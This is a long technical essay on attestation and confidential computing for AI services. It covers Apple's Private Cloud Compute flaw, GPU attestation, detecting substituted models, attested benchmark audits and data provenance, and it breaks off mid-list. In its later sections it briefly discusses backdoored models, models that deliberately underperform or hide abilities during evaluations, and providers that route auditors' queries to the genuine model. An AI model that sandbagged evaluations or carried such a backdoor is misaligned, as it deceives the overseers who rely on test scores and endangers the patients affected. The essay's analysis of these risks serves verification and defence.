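In May 2026 Apple disclosed a flaw in how the PCC software handled file paths. According to the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker in a privileged position on the network might have used it to obtain sensitive information. The entry lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected and rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, a medium severity.

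Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the finder's account, describes a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. A program that sets up each node at start-up unpacked archives without checking the file names inside them, so a crafted archive could place files where they didn't belong. In the published source, the function that should have validated the configuration for this step was empty. The finder, working in Apple's research environment, used the flaw to send a node's operational records to his own server. Apple paid him $150,000, the maximum on its 2024 list for an attack on request data from a privileged network position. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that the records included app names, token counts (which correspond to prompt length) and response times, and that the test involved no production systems.

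Every affected release could pass attestation because Apple had compiled the program with the fault in it and logged the resulting measurement. The measurement would have failed to match the log only if someone had removed the fault without logging a new release.

Cyber Security News also reports that attestation appeared to confirm the approved software but not the writable files that could change its behaviour, so a node that an attacker had altered could have looked the same as a clean one. Apple's 2024 announcement promised that the attestation would include all code on the node. That promise could still be true, because the file that redirected the records contained settings rather than code.

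This episode is some evidence in favour of Apple's approach, because an outsider found the flaw with tools that Apple had given to researchers, and Apple fixed it. It also shows that an empty validation function can stay in published source until somebody asks what it is for. We can't tell from one discovery how many similar flaws remain.

Attestation becomes useful again once a fix exists, because devices can refuse nodes that lack it. The Trusted Computing Group counts such recovery among the main reasons to use attestation. An append-only log still contains the flawed release, so the policy also needs to require a minimum version.

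NVIDIA is explicit about this limit in its design for confidential containers, in which a protected virtual machine receives the key to an encrypted model only after it passes attestation. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* names four exclusions:

- Vulnerabilities in the application, which the design does not prevent even when attestation confirms the software.
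- Attacks on availability, since the operator can refuse to start a workload or shut it down.
- Isolation that software provides without hardware support.
- Network and storage security, for which the application needs its own secure channels and confidential storage.

A bug in the hospital's summariser falls under the first exclusion, and a letter that the program saves to an ordinary disk falls under the last. The first matters so much partly because the summariser is in the trusted computing base. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) defines this base as all the hardware, firmware and software in which a bug might undermine the security of the entire system. The summariser stays in it even when a TEE takes the host's operating system out.

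### What was loaded and what ran later

After start-up, a program runs for days or weeks, and its behaviour can change in several ways while the recorded measurement stays the same.

| Change after start-up | Effect on the measurement | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The service downloads an extra module | None, unless the loader measures the module too | Measure each module before loading it, or forbid new code |
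| A measured interpreter runs a new script | None, because the interpreter is the same file | Measure scripts as well |
| Someone edits a settings file on a writable disk | None, if the measurement left the file out | Move the settings to a measured, read-only disk |
| A malformed letter overwrites part of the program's memory | None | Memory-safe languages and checks at run time |

Attestation can miss changes to a script, which is a text file of instructions that a program called an interpreter carries out. The machine hashes the interpreter, such as the one for Python, when it loads, but may treat the script as ordinary data and not hash it. In that case, if the summariser fetched a new script every morning, the hospital would see identical evidence each day, whether the script summarised the letters or sent them to a third party.

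An attacker can exploit memory corruption without adding a new file. Suppose the program reserves 200 bytes for a patient's name and is written in a language that doesn't check lengths. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction. Someone who can choose the name can then set that address and make the program run its own instructions in an order its authors never intended. Hashing the program file again would not reveal this, because the file hasn't changed.

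PCC nodes have defences against both kinds of change. They run only code from an Apple-signed list that nobody can alter while the node is running, and they block programs from generating new code in memory. Apple wrote the layers that control and dispatch requests in Swift, a language that prevents most errors of the kind just described. But Apple's security guide has a chapter on settings that Apple can change while a node is running, according to a copy of the guide's contents list captured by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. A reviewer has to find out what such settings can do, because the same code may behave differently when they change.

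### Proof of execution

Even if nothing changes after start-up, attestation doesn't connect a particular summary with a particular letter. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, distinguish ordinary attestation, which covers the installed software, from proof of execution, which covers one run of it. The verifier sends a nonce and names a function F, with an input if F needs one. A trusted part of the device watches F as it runs and aborts if anything interferes. It signs a proof only if F runs to completion after the nonce arrives:

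`proof = sign(nonce, H(F), entry point of F, input, output)`

The entry point is the instruction where F is supposed to begin. Including it prevents an attacker from jumping into the middle of F to skip a check at the start and presenting the result as a normal run.

Kiri and colleagues built their system for microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and appliances, and tested it on image classification with a camera. The device reads the camera inside the protected function, so the verifier can check the proof without seeing the picture. The verifier should be able to detect results fabricated without running F, results from another device or model, and results from a run that stopped early. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, which implies that the unprotected run took about 1.2 seconds. These figures come from a very small device, so they are weak evidence of the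 overhead on a server that runs a large language model.

This kind of proof would be most useful to the hospital after something had gone wrong. If a summary left out a penicillin allergy, the hospital could show which program had produced it and from which letter, and the provider couldn't claim that someone had altered the text later. But the proof would not have prevented the omission, because a program that regularly drops allergies gets a valid proof each time. Similarly, a safety filter can run exactly as written and still let a harmful request through.

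Proof of execution also assumes that F is sound. Kiri and colleagues make the model provider responsible for the correctness of F and concede that they cannot guarantee the integrity of results if F contains a vulnerability. An oversized input could corrupt F's memory even if the run started at the right instruction and finished normally, and the device would then sign the attacker's output. They also assume that the trusted part of the device has no vulnerabilities, and they exclude physical attacks.

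*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) places the remaining problem one step earlier, in the translation of a person's intention into a program. In its example, someone wants a car to stop at stop signs, a program turns this intention into rules, and the rules turn video into a command to brake. A trusted computer can certify that the command came from that program and that video, but not that the program captures the person's intention. If the program fails to recognise a sign behind a branch, the certificate for the resulting decision to drive on will still be valid.

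### Attesting properties instead of binaries

Two proposals from 2004 tried to attest the behaviour people care about without requiring an exact binary. One of them, *Semantic Remote Attestation*, by Haldar, Chandra and Franz, uses the hardware to attest a language virtual machine, a program that runs other programs, as Java's does. The virtual machine then examines the application on the verifier's behalf. Because it works with a high-level form of the code, it can analyse the application's structure or enforce a rule while the application runs, such as a limit on the addresses it may contact. The provider can release a new version of the application without the hospital having to change its list, as long as the new version still has the required property.

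Sadeghi and Stüble proposed the other approach in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. They objected that binary measurements stop matching after every update and reveal a machine's exact configuration, which a company could use to shut out rival operating systems. In one form of their proposal, a trusted third party certifies that certain configurations have a property, and the machine proves that it has the property without disclosing its configuration. The hospital could then require "keeps no copies" and accept both release 4.2 and release 4.3.

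Semantic attestation would make the hospital's policy much simpler, but someone still has to establish the property, so the hospital relies on the virtual machine and on whoever wrote the check. Such a check can be reliable for a narrow property, such as making no network calls. Broader properties are harder to check. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever store a letter. Practical tools therefore miss some bad programs, reject some good ones, or accept only programs written in a restricted way.

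With property certificates, the hospital relies on the certifier to establish the property by audit, testing or analysis. Suppose a certifier had declared in 2025 that only approved records could leave a PCC node. The declaration would have been wrong for the releases that contained the archive flaw, and a node running one of them would have kept presenting a valid certificate until the certifier withdrew it. An expert certifier will often judge software better than a hospital could, but a customer who sees only the property and not the software's hash can't look up whether a newly published flaw affects the machine it is using.

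### Programs that outsiders may not read

Cloud AI companies often treat the details of their systems as proprietary, as Apple observed in 2024. If the hospital may not read the program and nobody it trusts has done so, it learns from a passing result only that some fixed program is running. It can notice when the hash changes and ask the provider why. But a program's behaviour can vary while its hash stays the same. For example, the program could start copying letters on 1 January, or copy only those from a certain hospital.

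One proposed remedy is to run the audit itself inside a TEE:

1. An auditor publishes a checking program, A, which anyone can read.
2. The provider loads A and its private source code into a TEE.
3. A compiles the source into a binary, B, and runs its checks.
4. The TEE signs a report that contains the hash of A, the hash of B and the verdict.
5. When the hospital connects to the service, its software compares the service's measurement with the hash of B in the report.

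If the hardware is sound, the provider can't submit one program for the audit and run another, and it never has to show its source code to a person. The provider can also repeat the audit for every release, which is rarely affordable with human reviewers.

The verdict on B is only as reliable as A, the program that audits it. Suppose A confirms that B contains no instruction to write to a disk. B could still send the letters to another server, and the hospital would have to read A closely to see that "passed" covers only disk writes. A could instead use a language model to read B's source and give a broader judgement, but the model might overlook a fault, and the provider, who writes the code, could plant comments to mislead it. Either way, the audit does not cover settings or scripts that the service loads later.

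A dishonest provider could also submit version after version until one passes, then show the hospital only that report. If A misses a hidden copying routine 10 per cent of the time, and the provider submits 20 differently written versions with independent chances of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 - 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. The auditor could prevent this by issuing a single-use nonce for each attempt and publishing the number of failures, but somebody would have to run that service honestly.

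The hospital might prefer to write its own version of A, but the provider would have good reason to refuse, because a customer who can choose the questions can extract the secret code one answer at a time. In practice the two sides would have to agree on a checker or let an auditor they both accept choose one. A human auditor who reads the source under a confidentiality agreement and signs the hash of B provides much the same assurance. The attested version removes the risk that the auditor examined a different program or made up the verdict, but the checks are as likely to be too shallow in either case.

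## Which model ran, and what an attested test score means

The same program can usually serve different language models because it reads the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, from a separate file. A provider can replace a model of 70 billion weights with one of 8 billion without changing the program. If the machine measures only the program, the hospital's check passes with either model, and the premise of coverage fails for any claim about the model.

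### What a graphics processor reports

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), and recent NVIDIA chips produce attestation evidence of their own. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a verifier checks this evidence for the Hopper generation. The GPU signs a report that contains a nonce and a set of measurements. The report also identifies the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware, so the verifier can request the matching reference values from an NVIDIA service and compare them with the measurements. If they all match, the verifier accepts the chip as a genuine Hopper GPU that is in confidential mode and in an expected state.

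None of this concerns the model, because the GPU receives the weights later, as data. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, before the machine receives any secrets.

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes the security firm's tests of early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The GPU's report covered its start-up firmware, its fuses (settings burnt permanently into the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads into it, but not the driver itself. The driver runs on the main processor and helps set up the encrypted link to the GPU, so a malicious driver could undermine that link without invalidating the GPU's report. CENSUS concludes that the processor's attestation must cover the driver, for example through a disk whose contents the kernel checks against a hash.

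The two reports also have to describe the same computer. Otherwise an operator could pair good evidence from one machine's processor with a good report from a GPU somewhere else. Intel's verification service offers a combined check, but it did not work on Google's machines at the time, so the testers linked the reports by hand:

1. The client checks the virtual machine by the usual exchange. The signed processor report contains the client's nonce and the hash of a certificate that the virtual machine has just created.
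2. The client opens an encrypted connection on which it accepts only that certificate.
3. Software in the virtual machine confirms that the GPU's confidential mode is on and its development mode off, and requests the GPU's report with a nonce of its own.
4. The client receives the resulting token over the same connection, validates it with NVIDIA's service and applies its policy.

In step 3 the client relies on software in the virtual machine to query the GPU that will do the work, since the client does not choose the nonce or contact the GPU directly. The client has reason to trust that software only because the processor's report includes a measurement of it.

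CENSUS also found reference values that a customer could not trace to source code. Google let customers verify the virtual machine's firmware but did not publish the source, and Intel offered no way to rebuild the module that isolates TDX machines.

A large model may need several GPUs, and each must pass attestation. NVIDIA's Blackwell systems can combine up to eight GPUs in confidential mode and encrypt the links between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates.

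However, encryption does not protect everything that passes between the driver and a GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) intercepted the driver's commands and found that their contents were encrypted, but the headers of the command queues were readable from the host. Someone who controls the host could change those headers so that commands repeat, disappear or run in a different order, which may partly undermine the integrity of the computation. The attestation reports would look the same, because they are produced at start-up.

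### Getting the weights into the evidence

A provider can extend the evidence to the weights in two ways. Measured software can hash the weights as it loads them, or a key server can give the machine a key that decrypts only one weights file.

The program has to read the weights file into protected memory and hash that copy, because the host could alter the file on disk between the check and the loading. It then compares the hash with an expected value in the measured configuration, or puts it in the attestation report's custom data for the hospital to compare. Somebody also has to read the program to confirm that it uses the same weights it hashes.

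Anyone can download an open-weights model and compute the expected hash, but the hospital cannot do this for a private model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, suggest treating a private model's name as an alias for one particular hash, which the program checks every time it loads a model of that name. The hospital can then confirm that the model it uses on Friday is the one it tested on Monday, but not that the model has the size or training the provider advertises.

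Releasing a decryption key only after attestation protects the weights from theft, but it identifies the model only under two conditions. First, the measured program must reject any weights that do not decrypt with this key, since it could otherwise obtain the key and load another file. Second, anyone who holds the key must not use it to encrypt a different model. If the provider holds the key, the hospital has to trust the provider not to do this. A hash avoids this problem because it changes with the weights, no matter who prepared the file.

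### Catching a substituted model

Providers have a motive to swap models, because a customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell if a smaller one is answering. Cai and colleagues also consider subtler substitutions. A provider might serve a quantised model, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8, for example, roughly halves the memory the model needs and changes its answers slightly. Under heavy load, a provider might also send some requests to a variant with different training without saying so.

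Customers can look for such swaps by examining the answers. Cai and colleagues tried several methods on open-weights models, mostly to see whether they could tell a model from its 8-bit version.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the 8-bit version by its text | 48.7 to 51.7 per cent correct, where guessing gives 50 |
| Ask the model what it is | It names its family and developer; questions about size or precision succeed less than 5 per cent of the time |
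| Compare scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 78.2 per cent for Llama 3 70B, 77.8 per cent for its 8-bit version |
| Turn off random sampling and compare the text with that of a local copy | No exact match with the services tested in 100 prompts |
| Compare the probabilities of individual tokens (words or parts of words) with those from a local copy | The strongest signal, but it varies with hardware and software, and some providers do not disclose the probabilities |

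Classifiers are much more accurate when the substitute is a different model. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, the same kind of classifier identified entirely different models with about 98 per cent accuracy, and models of different sizes from the same series with about 80 per cent.

They also used a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. It scores the similarity of two answers by the number of positions at which they have the same token, and then compares averages:

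`D = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the reference answers - 2 × similarity between the two sets`

If one model produced both sets, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recomputes D each time. For smaller models, the test usually missed a switch to the 8-bit version. It did better on larger models, but a provider could defeat it by using the 8-bit version for only some of the answers. When 20 per cent of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged a switch about 5 per cent of the time, which is how often it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

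A provider can also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. This defeats benchmarks and questions about the model's identity, and could defeat the comparison of token probabilities.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a statistical test for services that relay requests to models, using 16 models from 10 families. Its benchmark includes services that answer some requests with a substitute model, and the test estimates the share of requests answered that way. Even if such tests become reliable, they will still rely on a sample of a service's answers.

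Attestation covers each connection instead. The hospital's software encrypts a letter only for a machine that has passed attestation, so the provider can't reserve the genuine model for auditors or divert every fifth letter to a cheaper machine. The measured program could still forward letters to a model elsewhere, but a reviewer can look for this in the source code. Cai and colleagues consider TEEs the most robust defence against substitution, but add that providers must choose to offer them and that customers must trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. A customer whose provider refuses can still run statistical tests without anyone's permission.

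The slowdown is a weak reason to refuse. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced throughput by 2.9 per cent and lengthened the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, throughput fell 15 per cent, but a commercial service rarely handles one request at a time. In NVIDIA's own test of a far larger model, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, throughput fell between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent on Blackwell hardware.

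### What a correct hash leaves open

The 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model have unrelated hashes, and fine-tuning (further training) also produces an unrelated hash. A hash mismatch therefore doesn't show how much two models differ. It could mean that the provider rounded the weights slightly or installed another company's model.

A matching hash can also mislead. Some serving programs can load a 16-bit file and round the weights to 8 bits in memory, so the file has the right hash but a quantised model is answering. An adapter, a small additional set of weights, can change a model's behaviour without changing the main file. The tokeniser, which turns text into the numbers a model processes, is also a separate component. The hospital's evidence has to cover all of these and the settings that determine how the program combines them.

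The same weights behave differently under different instructions. Most services begin every request with a system prompt, a standing instruction the customer may never see. Cai and colleagues gave three models from other developers the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", which made many of their answers about their own identity wrong. To save money, a provider of medical summaries might limit them to 50 words in its system prompt, and the model might then leave out an allergy it would otherwise have included.

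Sampling settings also affect a model's output, and changing them leaves the weights hash the same. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and uses them to pick a token at random. Suppose a model is summarizing a letter that prescribes 5 mg of a drug, and it gives "5" a probability of 0.9 and "50" a probability of 0.1. The summary will contain the wrong dose one time in ten at a temperature of 1, about one time in 80 at 0.5, and one time in four at 2.

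A hash also cannot show whether a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. If someone tampered with the training so that the model omits allergies whenever a letter mentions a certain clinic, the finished weights contain that behaviour, and every check correctly confirms that the service is running those weights.

### Linking a score to a model

Once the hospital knows which model it is using, it can ask how well that model performs. Developers publish test scores in model cards, short documents about a model's training and behaviour, but readers have to trust the developer's numbers. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) proposed running the test inside a TEE and signing the result there. Their system used Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, and it handled classifiers,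 which are much smaller than language models. They claimed negligible overhead for a program already running in a TEE. They relied on certificates from trusted outside bodies for properties that no program can compute, such as where a dataset came from.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models whose developer and auditor distrust each other. The developer won't hand over its weights, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret because a developer who knew them could train the model to answer them. Both send encrypted material to a TEE, which runs the test and publishes only the result. The design has three stages.

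Preparation is necessary if the full model M is too large for the TEE that will run the audit. A TEE running a published software image first passes attestation, and the developer then sends it M in encrypted form. The TEE decrypts M, produces a quantised version Mq, hashes both and signs the pair of hashes. It returns Mq to the developer in encrypted form and publishes the signed hashes in a public log.

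For the audit, a fresh TEE passes attestation in the same way. The developer uploads Mq, and the auditor uploads the audit code and the test data. The TEE runs the code in a sandbox, a restricted environment where neither the code nor the model can interfere with the measurements. The output is a single score R, which goes into the log with a statement linking it to the hashes of the model and the audit.

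When a customer later uses the service, another TEE downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own attestation. The developer loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the hash is wrong. It then answers the customer's prompt and signs a record that links the answer to the model and its score. With H for the hash function, the three statements are:

`preparation: sign(H(M), H(Mq))`

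`audit: sign(H(Mq), H(audit code and data), R)`

`use: sign(H(model), prompt, answer, R)`

Each signature also covers the measurement of the TEE's software. After a harmful summary, the hospital could use the last statement as evidence, just as it could use a proof of execution. The statement would also show what score the model had received.

The pseudocode for the audit stage omits the result, R, from the signed fields, although the protocol description says the attestation binds it. An implementation would have to follow the description, because if the signature did not cover R, a developer could attach a better score to a genuine audit.

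### Cost and results of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Because these enclaves have no GPU, they tested a small model, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (knowledge), XSum (short summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages that may provoke offensive answers). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors, once with the same number of cores as the enclave and once at the same hourly price, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

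| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same cores | Ordinary processor, same price | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Dollars per 100,000 tokens | 5.80 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

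The enclave used by Schnabl and colleagues costs about 48 times as much per token as a GPU and is 110 times slower. Their summary gives its cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but according to their own table, 21.7 is the ratio of an ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's. They expected a version with a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five.

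Later work suggests the overhead can be far smaller. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU, so they could test models of up to 8 billion weights without first shrinking the weights to 4 bits. For an evaluation, their system signs the hashes of the model, the tokeniser, the test data and the resulting score, together with the GPU's attestation. For quantisation, it signs the hashes of the model before and after, the tokeniser, the method and its settings. For an answer, it signs the hashes of the question, the model, the tokeniser and the answer, and in longer conversations it also signs a hash of the conversation so far.

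The next table gives the running times for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The baseline already runs inside the protected virtual machine, so the increase comes only from measuring and signing.

| Operation | Baseline | With attestation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 774 s | 813 s | 5.1% |
| MMLU, test data held in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 2.6% |
| MMLU, test data read from disk as needed | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
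| A single question | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 questions | 227 s | 256 s | 12.8% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages because they divide the extra time by the total time instead of the baseline. The single question takes three times as long, but by their measure its overhead is 66 per cent. Even by this measure, MMLU from disk (11.2 per cent) and the session (11.4 per cent) exceed the "<11%" their abstract gives for common operations.

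Most of the extra time for questions is spent hashing the 15-gigabyte model, which takes about 27 seconds whether one question follows or fifty. At that speed, hashing a one-terabyte model would take about half an hour. If a service hashes its weights only once, when it loads them, the added time would be very small over a day of use.

They also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a formal description of a protocol. It confirmed that an attacker who controls the host and the network can't forge or replay the evidence. The proof assumes that the hardware works as specified and treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one unit, so it does not cover a failure in the link between them. The proof also does not show whether the test is a good one.

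### What the number means

Suppose the hospital finds a log entry that links its model's hash to a score of 51.4 per cent on MMLU. If the hardware and the measured software are sound, this audit code produced this score when it ran this model on this data. The developer therefore did not invent the score, test a better model or remove the hardest questions, and an auditor could not have mixed up two sets of results. All of these can happen with an ordinary model card.

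The score depends heavily on how the audit code counts answers. In the enclave, the Llama model sometimes failed to answer in the required form, and the code marked those answers wrong. Excluding them would have raised its accuracy from 51.4 to 57.4 per cent. The code also skipped any prompt longer than the model's configured input limit. If the hospital's longest letters concern its most complicated patients, a test with that rule would leave out the cases that matter most. For toxicity, another small model classified answers as offensive or not, so the 2.4 per cent also depends on that model's classifications.

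Chance also affects an attested score. The same 4-bit model scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 per cent in three set-ups, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences to random sampling. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the signed figure of 51.4 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 47 to 56 per cent. A developer could also repeat the audit and publish only the best run. To prevent this, the log would have to record every attempt, as with attested code audits.

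An accurate score can still measure the wrong thing. Schnabl and colleagues present MMLU as one of three AI safety benchmarks, but a model that knows more law or chemistry isn't necessarily safer for patients. XSum is closer to the hospital's task, but its score reflects how similar a summary is to a reference text, so a summary that changes 5 mg to 50 mg could still score highly.

The model may also have seen the questions during training, because MMLU, XSum and ToxicChat are public. A model can score well on questions it has memorised, and the hash of the test set does not show whether it has seen them before. Secret questions, which this design allows, are a better defence than any signature on a public test. Secrecy would not help with a model that deliberately underperforms in evaluations, a problem that Schnabl and colleagues mention. The TEE would still sign the misleading score if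 a model hid a dangerous ability during the test.

The preparation stage also means that the audited model may differ from the deployed one. Schnabl and colleagues say it lets a developer deploy the original model, M, while convincing others that the audit of the quantised model, Mq, is a valid approximation. The signed pair of hashes shows only that the TEE produced Mq from M by quantisation. Whether the two behave alike has to be tested, and the prototype's evidence is mixed. In a separate comparison that counted only valid answers, the 4-bit model scored 56.2 per cent on MMLU and the 8-bit model 57.5. The 16-bit model on the GPU did better than the enclave by 7.5 points, though it also had a different context size. The 2-, 4- and 8-bit models gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500, too few to reveal anything but a large difference. Similar averages could also hide a rare error that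 occurs at only one precision, and a dishonest developer could try to train a model that behaves well only after quantisation. Auditing the exact version that will serve customers would be safer, and protected GPUs now make this practical for models that fit on them.

The hospital could get a more useful score by commissioning its own test. It might supply 500 anonymised letters, each with a known allergy, along with audit code that counts the summaries omitting it. The TEE would keep the letters from the developer and the weights from the hospital. If the signed result showed no omissions, the hospital could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true omission rate is below about 0.6 per cent. Across 20,000 such letters a year, that could still mean up to about 120 missed allergies. The estimate assumes that the test letters resemble the ones the hospital will send, and that the service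 uses the same system prompt and sampling settings as the test.

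## What can be attested about data

An attested test score is a poor guide to how a service will perform if the test letters are unlike the real ones, and checking the machine cannot reveal that difference. The same problem arises wherever data enters an attested system. People collect and clean the data, a program trains on it or answers from it, a reader receives the output, and eventually somebody has to delete what remains. Attestation covers only the steps in which a measured program handles the data.

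| Link | What a measured program can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Very little, unless the program reads the sensor itself | Whether the data is true, and whether anyone had the right to use it |
| Cleaning | That this cleaned file came from that original | Whether the cleaning rules removed something important |
| Training | That this program produced these weights from this file | What the starting weights had already learned, and from what |
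| Use | That this output came from this input and this model | Whether the output is right |
| Output | Which output left the protected environment | Who copied it afterwards |
| Deletion | That the service runs code which doesn't store the data | Whether copies exist elsewhere |

### Which bytes went in

A measured program can bind any data to a result in much the same way as a proof of execution binds a summary to a letter:

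`record = sign(H(input), H(program), H(output))`

Anyone who later has the input and output can recompute their hashes and compare them with the record. If the hashes match, and the hardware and program are sound, the output came from that input.

Duddu and colleagues' Laminator gives the verifier a list of which program may make which claim, because any program could obtain a signature on the words "accuracy 99 per cent". Several records can form a chain, so if one links a training file to a model's hash and another links the same model to an answer, a reader can trace the answer back to the training file. The paper's largest text classifier, which has about two million weights, took 59 hours to train inside the TEE, and measuring and signing added an eighth of a second.

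*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that existing systems of this kind attest a whole TEE rather than the individual operations inside it. So if the summariser handles fifty letters at once, the hospital relies on the program to match each summary with the right letter.

A hash identifies the contents of a letter but doesn't show whether they are true. If a clerk typed 50 mg where the doctor had dictated 5 mg, the record would correctly identify the letter with the wrong dose. The bytes also don't show whether the patient agreed to this use of her letter. A developer could remove a thousand letters about patients who were harmed before giving the file to the program, and the record would accurately describe the file that was left. The camera in Kiri and colleagues' experiment reduces the risk of false data because the protected program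 reads the picture directly, but someone could still hold a photograph in front of the lens.

Developers can add statements about where data came from. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that they sign a list of dataset identifiers, versions and sampling rules and bind it to the hash of the finished model. This binding prevents a developer from attaching the list to a different model, but the developer still writes the list, so its account of the data's origin is an asserted claim. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data". It cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. An honest developer who copies the licence from such a dataset's description may therefore sign a false statement.

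A patient might want evidence that nobody trained on her letter. A training record can supply that evidence if the measured program read only the listed file and started from random weights. But most developers start from an existing model, and the record doesn't cover that model's earlier training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) attempts to prove such negative claims with formal guarantees.

### Proportions in a training set

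A program can count how many letters concern women, even though it can't judge whether a letter is true. Regulators have an interest in such counts. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for instance, required datasets for high-risk systems to have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people concerned. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) tried three methods, none of which used a TEE, for proving a proportion without showing the data to the verifier.

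The method that needs the least computation infers the proportion of women in the training data from the model's weights. The verifier trains about a thousand small models on its own data with various proportions of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the required proportion from the first layer of weights. The table gives the share of honest models the classifier accepted when its threshold was set to accept 5 per cent of the models that should have failed.

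| Data and property | Lowest value tested | A middle value | Highest value tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, share of women | 100% (no women) | 13% (half women) | 100% (all women) |
| X-rays of hands, share of women | 96% (20% women) | 53% (half women) | 95% (80% women) |
| Citations between papers, average links per paper | 100% (9 links) | 24% (11 links) | 100% (17 links) |

A classifier that accepted models at random would score 5 per cent here, so 13 per cent is close to useless. The middle values also had a tolerance of one step either way, so for the census anything from 40 to 60 per cent women counted as half. The method works best on very lopsided datasets, which a regulator would rarely ask for.

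A dishonest trainer can also cheat by making small changes to the first layer and then retraining the other layers to restore the model's accuracy. On the citation data, the verifier's classifier accepted every model altered this way. Training the classifier on altered models as well stopped the cheating on that data. On the census data, the improved classifier still accepted up to 35 per cent of the altered models, and in one setting it accepted more than before (19 per cent instead of 10). Duddu and colleagues still count the improved method as robust, which seems generous given the census results.

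Their cryptographic method makes no such errors. The trainer splits every number in the dataset into two parts that look random on their own. In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, 42 could become 77 and 65, because their sum, 142, is equivalent to 42. Two servers each receive one part, and together they compute the proportion and train the model without either seeing the data. The verifier has to trust that the servers follow the protocol and don't share what they hold. Computing the proportion takes few resources, but the joint training took 18 to 35 minutes and exchanged 229 to 1,438 gigabytes, for networks of only a few layers.

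The third method combines the other two, using the classifier first and the cryptography only when a trainer disputes a rejection. This lets honest trainers overturn a wrong rejection, and it takes less computation on average than using the cryptography for everyone. But a trainer who was wrongly accepted has no reason to appeal, so the 5 per cent false acceptance rate remains unless the verifier also makes random spot checks.

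A TEE makes most of this machinery unnecessary. In Laminator, a measured program counts the records, and the processor signs the proportion together with the dataset's hash. This added 36 milliseconds for the census data and 1.1 seconds for a set of face photographs. The count still depends on the labels in the file, so a trainer who relabelled 2,000 men as women would get a valid certificate from either the hardware or the cryptographic method. The proportion of women also doesn't show their ages, so a dataset that is half women could contain none over 80.

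### Auditing a fine-tuning job

Suppose the hospital now pays a provider to fine-tune a proprietary model on the hospital's letters. The hospital never sees the weights, so it can't easily tell whether the provider ran all three passes over the data that it charged for or stopped after one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system built for this situation. The training runs on ordinary GPUs, and a TEE later repeats a sample of the work.

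A language model passes numbers through a stack of layers, and training adjusts the model's weights a little at each of many steps. AFTUNE divides this work into a grid of blocks, for example four layers by eight steps.

1. Before any contract, the provider publishes the hash of its base model.
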